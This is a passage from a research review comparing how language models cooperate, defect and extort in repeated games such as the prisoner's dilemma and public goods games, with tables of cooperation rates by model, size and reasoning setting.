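| | Reply to the latest version | Reply to all earlier versions | Reply to the equilibrium so far |
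|---|---|---|---|
| **Colonel Blotto** | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| **Tennis coach** | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| **All-pay auction** | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

Replying only to the latest version made the model's strategies cycle. In Colonel Blotto, each version beat the one before but could lose to older ones, and the pattern repeated every three rounds. Replying to all earlier versions avoided this and beat Llama's unaided answers in both Colonel Blotto and the tennis game. None of the methods did well in the auction. Two never converged, and the third only tied with the unaided answers and lost to the version of Llama that reasoned about its opponent before answering.

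Kempinski and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the equilibrium method reaches a true equilibrium. The proof relies on the method eventually adding every possible move to the set, after which the program can calculate the equilibrium exactly. This requires only that the model has some chance of suggesting each move, so a random number generator would also reach equilibrium, though a good model should do so sooner.

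A strategy with zero exploitability is safe against the worst possible opponent, while a Bayesian player tries to earn the most against the opponents it expects. Low exploitability therefore doesn't make play Bayesian-optimal. A Bayesian player who knew that Llama tended to leave battlefields empty should take advantage of that, even at some risk of being exploited.

The simulator also has to model the right game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all three methods settled within two rounds of refinement on a strategy with zero exploitability. In a single-round game, that strategy can only be defection, which would do poorly against grim trigger in a repeated game. Kang's program avoids this mistake because it simulates whole strategies over many rounds.

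### Training against a varied pool

A model that could plan for itself wouldn't need a simulator. Qiu and colleagues trained models to copy a Bayesian player's choices, but Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, had small neural networks learn from their own results. The networks played prisoner's dilemma matches of 100 rounds. In each round, both players got 1 point if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, that player got 2 points and the other lost 1.

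Each network played half its matches against another learning network and half against a simple scripted partner. A scripted partner had one probability of cooperating in the first round and a separate one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew all five at random for each partner. They didn't tell the network which kind of partner it had, so it could find out only from the moves.

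The scripted half of the pool is fixed, so a player that maximizes its average score against those partners is solving the same problem as a Bayesian-optimal player whose prior is that half of the pool. If training worked perfectly, the network would play Bayesian-optimally against them, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

The researchers used two training methods. One is a standard form of *reinforcement learning*, which makes moves more likely if they led to better results than expected. The other, *predictive policy improvement*, is more like Kang's procedure. A network learns to predict everything that happens in a match, including its own moves. Before each move, it uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts toward the action with the better simulated result. The researchers then retrain the network on the matches it has played, so that some of the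 benefit of planning carries over to the moves it would make without simulating. They present this method as a practical approximation of the embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues; the two papers share several authors.

With either method, networks that trained in the mixed pool came to cooperate with each other. The networks instead ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues either removed the scripted partners from the pool or told each network at the start who its partner was. Their proposed explanation involves extortion.

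### How extortion leads to cooperation

Extortion in this sense means making cooperation the other player's best option while leaving that player with the smaller share. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, one such strategy works as follows.

| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 11/13 |
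| **Only the partner defected** | 1/2 |
| **Only the extortioner defected** | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 |

In a long match, the extortioner's average gain above 1 point a round is three times the partner's, whatever the partner does. If the partner always defects, both end up with 1 point a round. If the partner always cooperates, it averages about 1.9 and the extortioner about 3.7. The partner does best by always cooperating, even though the split is unfair.

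Extortion works well against a player who learns quickly, because that player will find that its best response is to give in. A stubborn player who refused would do worse, but the extortioner would gain nothing extra. Weis and colleagues tested the idea in stages.

1. They trained a network only against scripted partners. It learned to identify a new partner within a match and move to the best response.
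2. They froze this network and trained a second one against it. The second network learned to extort the first, using its readiness to adapt to push it into unfair cooperation.
3. They took two networks that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, within matches and from one match to the next.

The third result makes sense because each network is now both extorting and being extorted. Two copies of the extortion strategy in the table would eventually defect forever and get 1 point a round. Either would earn more by cooperating, so each network has a reason to cooperate more. Once both do, neither can keep the larger share.

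In the mixed pool, all of this happens at once. The scripted partners keep the networks adapting during a match, which lets each network influence the other. A network that knows who its partner is doesn't need to infer this from the moves, so it never learns to adapt during a match. Its partner then can't influence it, and the pressure toward cooperation disappears.

The evidence for the separate stages is stronger for predictive policy improvement than for standard reinforcement learning. With standard reinforcement learning, pairs of extortioners at first moved toward cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. The two methods also produced different kinds of extortion. The network trained with standard reinforcement learning earned about 1.25 points a round from its victim, more than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual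 cooperation. The network trained with predictive policy improvement earned about 0.9, which was more than its victim earned but less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

Partway through training in the mixed pool, the networks mostly defected once they had identified a scripted partner that didn't behave like tit-for-tat. They cooperated with each other for the same reason they exploited partners that didn't retaliate, which was to earn more points. Judged by the payoff gap, this is how a selfish Bayesian player should play.

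### From small networks to language models

Weis and colleagues think the approach could scale up, because language models already adapt to what is in their prompts and train on varied text and tasks. The networks in their experiments are far more limited than language models. Each summarizes the match so far in only 128 numbers and plays only the prisoner's dilemma.

All the matches lasted exactly 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for an endless game because their networks are too small to make use of the ending. A more capable learner, such as a language model, could count the rounds, and backward induction might then lead it to stop cooperating. Training matches of random length would remove that problem.

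Cooperation also depended on which players were in the training pool. A language model's training text describes many kinds of players, but reading about them is different from playing against them for points. The experiment on small networks doesn't show whether variety in the text would be enough to produce cooperation, or whether developers would have to add matches against varied partners.

Weis and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that apply related ideas to language models. *Learning robust social strategies with large language models*, by Piche and colleagues, belongs to a line of work that explicitly models how a partner will learn from each match. *Opponent shaping in LLM agents*, by Segura and colleagues, belongs to a line of work that trains one player over a longer horizon, covering several of its partner's updates. Both approaches build in more about the partner's learning than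 the mixed pool does, so neither would show whether a varied pool is enough for a language model.

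## Do larger and newer models cooperate more?

The small networks that Weis and colleagues trained learned to cooperate because it earned them points. Commercial language models start the games with tendencies from their training, and these don't change consistently as models get larger or newer. Cooperation rose with each release in Google's Flash line but fell in OpenAI's smallest models. Within one family of open models, the largest cooperated far more than the smallest in the prisoner's dilemma but far less in a public goods game.

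A model may cooperate more because it plans better, because it gives more weight to the other player's points, or because it meets more opponents who cooperate, so its cooperation rate doesn't directly measure its disposition to cooperate.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

The broadest comparison is Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026), in which 25 models from seven developers made 826,990 decisions across 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds.

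The models differed much more in how often they cooperated than in their scores for coordination games or strategic depth, which includes tasks such as guessing two thirds of the average guess. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, compared with about 0.5 for cooperation when calculated from the published averages.

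Affonso suggests that models learn strategic logic from similar training texts, while each company's later training shapes how willing they are to cooperate. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the training. Affonso also calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation. In the published averages, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between models, but dividing the same models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Cooperation rates among OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5% to 53.7%.

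The cooperation rate also pools ten different games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the harshest version, a lone defector gets 7 points instead of 5, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. A lower cooperation rate can therefore give both players higher scores in that version.

### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

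The table shows how often some of the models cooperated overall, right after the opponent cooperated, and right after it defected. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other and scripted opponents, with five matches for each pairing and game. The nine frontier models played only the scripted opponents, once each.

| | Opponents | All rounds | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
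| **GPT-4o Mini** | Models and scripts | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| **GPT-4.1 Mini** | Models and scripts | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | Models and scripts | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| **GPT-4.1 Nano** | Models and scripts | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | Models and scripts | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | Scripts | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5.3** | Scripts | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
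| **GPT-5.4** | Scripts | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | Models and scripts | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Models and scripts | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | Models and scripts | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | Scripts | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | Scripts | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Models and scripts | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
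| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Scripts | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |

Affonso reports that OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations. But this series starts with a Mini model and ends with a Nano, OpenAI's smallest size, so it mixes size with generation. Cooperation still fell within the Mini tier, from 50.3% to 6.3%, and within the Nano tier, from 15.1% to 1.5%. The larger models show no such trend. GPT-5.3 cooperated much less than GPT-4.1, but the newer GPT-5.4 reversed most of that drop, with a rate of 48.4%.

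The paper incorrectly warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That upgrade raises the defection rate from about 50% to 94%, a large increase but less than a doubling. The 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

Cooperation instead rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8%. Much of this rise could be a gain in skill. Gemini 2.0 Flash defected almost regardless of what its opponent did, while Gemini 3 Flash usually returned cooperation and almost never forgave defection. The newer model's strategy does better against opponents such as tit-for-tat, so a purely selfish player would also prefer it. The rise may not have lasted, since Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro, and their confidence intervals don't overlap.

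Anthropic's four larger models cooperated in 69.0% to 71.5% of rounds, about 30 points more than Haiku 4.5, its small model. Affonso takes this as a sign that cooperation grows with a model's capacity. But Haiku also played models that nearly always defect. Its opponents had cooperated in the previous round 50% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's and Haiku had reacted as it usually did, its cooperation rate would have been about 14 points higher, a bit under half the gap. This probably overstates the effect of the different opponents, because Opus prompted some of that cooperation by cooperating itself. The rest of the gap comes from how the models react, since Opus cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent did, compared with 69% for Haiku.

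### Size within a family

Open models allow a cleaner test of the effect of size. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open models in August 2026, including several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. Copies of each model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in pairs and a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. In the public goods game, each player received 20 points a round, and each point a player contributed gave all four players 0.4 points each.

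| | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share contributed in the last public goods round |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 4B** | 0% | 100% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 100% | 100% |
| **Qwen3 14B** | 85% | 50% |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 95% | 0% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 100% | 48% |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 100% | 79% |
| **Qwen1.5 7B** | 7% | 89% |

Neither larger nor newer models consistently cooperated more. By the last round of the public goods game, the largest Qwen3 model had moved to the selfish equilibrium, and each copy ended with 20 points, compared with 32 for each copy of the smallest. In Qwen2.5, however, the larger model contributed more. From Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 7% to 100%, while final contributions in the public goods game fell by almost half.

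The 4B model never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and contributed everything in the public goods game, even though the two games pose much the same dilemma. This makes it hard to call the model cooperative or uncooperative. It gave identical answers in all thirty runs of each game, so it may have been producing a fixed response to the wording.

Cooperation also depended heavily on irrelevant details of the prompt. When Bin Tareaf reversed only the order in which the two actions were listed, Qwen3 14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped by 58 points, which is as large as many of the differences between models. The results are also weak evidence about frontier models, because all the models tested were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, some of them in compressed form, and the Qwen3 models answered with their reasoning mode switched off.

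*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a short post about an informal tournament, reports that larger models defected less than smaller ones in the same series. More than 100 models played about 10,000 repeated games against each other, which is only about two games per pair. The post doesn't give the defection rates, the model sizes or the number of series, and it ranks models by wins, which is a poor measure of play in this game. The result matches the difference between Qwen3's smallest and largest models in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is much weaker evidence than a study with published data.

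Full-size GPT-5 also seems far more cooperative than GPT-5 Nano. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked five models for an opening move and for their next move after each possible outcome of the previous round, fifty times each. GPT-5 always opened with cooperation and always cooperated again after mutual cooperation. GPT-5 Nano opened with cooperation in only 2% of Affonso's matches. The two studies used different prompts, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

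Llama 3.3 70B took part in both studies, and its results show how much the prompt can matter. Pal and colleagues found that it always cooperated after mutual cooperation and cooperated 26% of the time after its partner exploited it, much like a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. In Affonso's games, it cooperated slightly more often after its opponent defected (22%) than after its opponent cooperated (14%). A possible reason, based on Affonso's supplementary notes, is that the letter standing for cooperation may have changed from round to round, which could easily lead a weaker model to misread the record.

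### Stakes, costs and language

Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the best plan for a player who maximises expected points, unless it also changes what the player expects of its partner. Language models nevertheless play differently when payoffs are scaled. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10 and wrote the prompts in English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese.

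On average, cooperation was higher at the two higher stakes than at the lowest for every model and in every language. Claude's rate rose by about 25 percentage points, while Mistral's barely changed. The researchers compared this with an evolutionary model, in which higher stakes favour defection because larger differences in payoff make the more successful strategy spread through the population faster.

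Huynh and colleagues attribute the contrast to training that makes models more helpful and to human patterns of reasoning in the training text. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. A language model isn't a population under selection, so there was little reason to expect it to behave like one. The more relevant benchmark is an individual player who maximises expected points, and that player would ignore the multiplier. A model might reasonably expect its partner to be more careful when more is at stake, but nobody measured whether the models did.

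The language of the prompt made about as much difference as the choice of model. As the stakes rose, cooperation changed most with French prompts and increased steadily with Vietnamese prompts. Native speakers checked the translations, so an outright mistranslation of the rules is unlikely to be the cause. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which uses the same testing software, also reports that language sometimes matters as much as the model. A ranking of models by cooperation in English may therefore not hold in another language.

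Changing the payoffs relative to each other does alter the best plan. Pal and colleagues gave each player 10 points for mutual cooperation and $x$ for mutual defection, while a lone defector got $10+x$ and a lone cooperator got 0. By the earlier formula, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is at least $x/10$, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain as $x$ rises. GPT-5 cooperated less as $x$ rose and came close to always defecting at the highest values. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same strategy for every value of $x$ below 10.

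The two models also differed when the researchers raised the chance of the game ending after each round from 1% to 50%. GPT-5 became less willing to restore cooperation after a defection, while Claude's strategy didn't change. GPT-5 was the newer of the two, and its advantage was that it adjusted to the incentives, as a Bayesian-optimal player would, not that it cooperated more or less.

### Partners who choose alike

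A model's beliefs about its partner also affect how much it cooperates. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The paper was a poster at a symposium during ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2026.

Models sometimes cooperate more with a partner they take to be a copy of themselves. They may favour copies of themselves, or they may expect a copy to choose as they do. The experiments support the second explanation, because models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's would behave this way, but so could one that expects a like-minded partner to cooperate and reciprocates.

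The finding concerns how models respond to a correlation, and doesn't establish how strongly the choices of two real models are correlated. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that telling models how similar their partner is can induce cooperation, but that models differ drastically in how they use this information.

Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be rational moved some model families toward cooperation and others away from it. The word "rational" may be partly responsible, because causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to defect against a copy of oneself. Two models could therefore follow the instruction and still act in opposite ways. An experimenter who wants to test skill should instead state the goal in terms of points.

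The researchers could predict about half of the variation in a model's behaviour in new scenarios after testing it in five to ten trial scenarios. Models therefore have tendencies that carry over across situations, but researchers have to measure them for each model.

### Cooperating in the last round

The sharpest differences in Affonso's study appear in the tenth round, when both players know that the game is about to end.

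| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |

The selfish optimum against tit-for-tat is to cooperate nine times and then defect, and Gemini 3 Pro's play is close to this. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed their play at the end. The older Sonnet 4.5 cut its cooperation by almost half there, so the newer Sonnet model was further from the selfish optimum.

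Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as a *terminal value*, something worth having for its own sake, and notes that Claude mentions fairness in its written reasoning even in the last round. But Affonso accepts that the models may just not tend to apply backward induction. Defecting in the last round requires only the first step of backward induction. As Pal and colleagues point out, defecting there earns more whatever a player believes about its opponent. A model that still cooperates in that round either is not choosing only to maximize its own points or has failed to take into account that no more rounds follow.

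An experimenter can tell these apart by changing only the stated goal. They tell the model that only its own points count, then have it play ten rounds against tit-for-tat. If it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, it could plan all along, and its earlier cooperation came from a different goal. If it cooperates to the end, asking it what each move would earn in the last round would help show whether it planned badly or has another goal that the instruction didn't override. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but didn't do so on a large scale.

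The first nine rounds matter because an instruction to be selfish can make a model play worse. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost all the time. Against a partner who reciprocates, defecting that often earns far less than cooperating. The models evidently associated the instruction with defection without calculating which strategy would earn the most. In a separate experiment without that sentence, the same three models and Llama cooperated in every round of a ten-round game with a known end, while GPT-5 defected only in the last round. No experiment combined the selfish instruction with a known end, as the test requires.

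A model can also defect in the last round out of habit. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation earned more in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3 32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of last rounds, which lowered its score. It may have learned from its training text that players defect at the end. A sound test therefore needs this version of the game as a control, because a model that bases its choices on the payoffs will defect at the end only when defecting earns more.

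The size of the temptation gives a further clue. Suppose, as with the Bayesian Reciprocator, that a model gives its partner's points a weight of $w$. If it expects the partner to cooperate in the last round and a lone defector gets $T$ points, it should cooperate when

$$w\ge\frac{T-3}{3}.$$

In Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, $T$ is 4, 5, 6 or 7, and the required weight is 1/3, 2/3, 1 or 4/3, respectively. A model with a weight of 0.8 would cooperate at the end of the first two versions and defect in the others, while a model that copies its opponent's last move would play the same way in all four. The published averages pool the versions, but anyone could use the public data to check whether a model's play differs between them.

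Replacing the partner also removes the reason to cooperate now in order to encourage cooperation later. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when the partners were shuffled. Most of the language models showed no similar drop. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, Gemma's rate fell from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. The prospect of playing with the same partner again can't explain cooperation that continues when partners are shuffled. These models may have been disposed to cooperate with strangers, or they may not have detected that their partner had changed.

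## Does more reasoning make models less cooperative?

Reasoning before answering made most models from 2024 and early 2025 much less cooperative in single-round games, where defecting earns more whatever the other players do. The evidence from repeated games is mixed. Some models cooperate less when they reason, and others hardly change. Newer reasoning models cooperate about as often as the models they replaced, or more often. Much depends on whether a model works out only the payoffs of the current round or also considers how the other players will respond.

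### Single-round games

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a public goods game in a group of four. Each player could keep 100 points or contribute all of them. The researchers doubled the contributions and split them equally among the four players, so a contributor got back only 50 of its own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop.

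GPT-4o generated the content of the steps itself. In one example, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt hadn't said what the player should aim for. In another test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to reflect on its answer and respond again, which cut cooperation by about 58%. This test is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a request to answer again may suggest that the first answer was wrong.

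They also compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials for each model and game. Both games in the table lasted a single round.

| Without and with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking** | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
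| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on** | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Cooperation fell in every pair. The Claude pair is the cleanest comparison because it is a single model with reasoning switched off and on, and its cooperation fell by only 4 and 6 points. The other pairs are separately released models that may differ in more than reasoning.

A player who wants only its own points should defect in these games, so lower cooperation isn't a mistake in itself. It becomes one when the same players meet again and a player loses more by defecting than it gains. Li and Shirado therefore put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. At the start, they told the models only that future interactions were uncertain.

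Groups of four GPT-4o copies cooperated almost all the time and earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 copies cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. These figures appear to count only a group's total gain from cooperating, which can't exceed 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. o1 cooperated more over time when it played with GPT-4o, so it wasn't an unconditional defector. But GPT-4o cooperated less over time, and groups with two copies of each ended below 50% cooperation.

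### A public goods game with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Each agent also had another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend on rewarding or punishing each other after seeing what everyone in the group had contributed. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3.

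In a group of $n$, an agent gets back $1.6/n$ tokens for each token it contributes. That is 0.23 tokens in a group of seven and 0.8 in a group of two, so the agent earns more that round by keeping the token. An agent alone in its group gets back 1.6 and should contribute everything. If all seven agents in a group contribute everything and nobody punishes, each ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes.

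The researchers ran the game between January and March 2025. They counted an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Free riders | Chose sanctions | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.71 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 14.88 | 0% | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.34 | 0% | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.71 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
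| **o1-mini** | 5.39 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 39.8 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.24 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.28 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.07 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.57 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 37.0 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed an average of 18.3 tokens, close to Llama's figure, but they relied mainly on punishment, while the models preferred rewards.

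The three o3-mini rows compare a single model at different reasoning settings, and they show the opposite trend. Contributions rose from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57 tokens as reasoning effort increased, while payoffs fell. Higher contributions can't explain the fall, because each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. With an average contribution of $c$ and no punishment, the average payoff would be $40+0.6c$. By this calculation, punishment reduced the average payoff by about 2 tokens per agent per round at low effort, 5 at medium and 11 at high.

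These averages rest on little data. Most models had five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one each. The high-effort average also combines mostly high and low contributions, with at least 15 tokens in 66% of cases and 5 or fewer in 30%. The comparison between model types is between models that developers had trained to reason at length and models that reasoned because a prompt asked them to. The prompts asked every model to write its reasoning before its choice, and the prompt for choosing a group told them to "reason deeply".

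Changing the rules and wording did not remove the contrast between o1-mini and Llama. Oddly, o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.43 tokens with a multiplier of 2.5, which reduces what a player loses by contributing and increases what the group gains. That was a single run, so the drop may be noise, but it gives no sign that o1-mini was adjusting to the incentive.

### Is free-riding the best plan here?

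Free-riding can be Bayesian-optimal in this game, depending on how the player expects the others to react. When all seven agents are in the group without sanctions, contributing a token costs the player 0.77 tokens, and each token that another agent contributes gives the player 0.23. A contribution therefore increases the player's total payoff only if it makes the others contribute at least 3.4 more tokens in later rounds. If the player expects the others to ignore what it does, it should contribute nothing.

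But suppose each of the other six contributes the average of what the rest of the group contributed in the previous round. One extra token then raises their combined contributions by 1 token in the next round, 5/6 of a token in the round after that, and so on, approaching 6 tokens in total. The total passes 3.4 after five rounds. A selfish player who knew the game lasted 15 rounds should then contribute in the first ten and nothing in the last five. The agents didn't know the length, so they had less reason to stop.

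Sanctions can make contributing worthwhile even within a round. An agent in a group of seven gains 15.4 tokens by withholding all 20, but would lose 18 if each of the other six members spent one token to punish it. A purely selfish agent has no immediate reason to pay for punishment, though, so sanctions only deter agents who expect others to punish anyway.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote a rationale from o1-mini that covers some of this. In it, o1-mini writes that the others usually contribute around 10 tokens and are unlikely to contribute more without sanctions, and concludes that it should contribute nothing. It doesn't consider that they might contribute less if it free-rides. That looks myopic, but the group-level record is harder to judge. o1-mini's contributions declined over the rounds, as they would for a player who at first expected its partners to contribute and then learned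 that they were free-riding. Once the other six copies contribute nothing, contributing nothing is the best response.

Llama's cooperation isn't clearly the result of better reasoning. Its quoted rationale is that contributing all 20 tokens maximises the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", which is false within the round. The rationale also includes a sound reason, that a large contribution might influence how others use rewards and punishments. Llama's groups earned 7 more tokens per agent per round than o1-mini's, but this doesn't show that an individual Llama agent would have lost by free-riding on the other six.

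The experiment can't give a payoff gap, because it used no scripted partners and its prompts stated no goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left the goal out to see the models' own tendencies.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes standard and thinking versions of two models playing repeated games. The thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time, 2 percentage points less than the standard version, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a point. These differences are much smaller than those between developers and between model generations. However, the standard versions also wrote some visible reasoning before choosing, so the comparison only tests the effect of additional reasoning.

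*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how models played with and without written reasoning. Two or three copies of an open model played for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another and instructed them to aim for long-term total reward. They also varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80.

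With 80 rounds visible, removing the reasoning generally raised cooperation. In the game where the difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. Reasoning also lowered cooperation by 77 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and 65 for Gemma 3 12B. These examples aren't typical, because Liu and colleagues chose the most difficult game for each model. In the prisoner's dilemma with 80 rounds visible, five of the seven models cooperated in every round even with reasoning.

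The models that stopped cooperating were responding to the record of past defections. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in a trust game with invented mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially. Responding to the record is reasonable, since past defection is evidence that the others will keep defecting. But with a 99% chance of another round, a selfish player should try hard to escape mutual defection. With the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, one cooperative move loses 1 point if the opponent ignores it and gains about 197 if the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, so it is worth trying if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds with two rounds visible and 21% with 80, and was probably giving up far too easily.

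### Newer reasoning models

The 2025 experiments used models such as o1, which OpenAI has since replaced. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested later models in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude 3.5, which answers directly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can reason first, both cooperated 57% of the time. OpenAI's rate rose from 43% for GPT-4o to 54% for GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 3 cooperated 52% of the time. These results show no collapse in cooperation like the one from GPT-4o to o1.

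These averages combine two very different kinds of play. The three newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner, who always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, but in only 18% with an extortionist. Their choices depended more on the partner's behaviour than the older models' choices did. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the facial expressions the partner had shown.

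The comparison between generations doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The newer models also differ in training and size, and the researchers asked them to explain every move, which they didn't ask of the older models in the main runs. De Melo and colleagues say a clean test would vary the amount of thinking while keeping the model fixed.

### Why would reasoning reduce cooperation?

One explanation is that reasoning helps a model identify which action earns the most in a single round. De Melo and colleagues tested whether models could do this with the *harmony game*, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time and often tried to match their partner instead, while the newer ones cooperated in every round. Some of the older models' cooperation in other games may likewise have come from misreading the payoffs. But a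 model can identify the best-paying action and still choose another. Claude 3.7, for example, cooperated almost as often with its thinking switched on as with it off.

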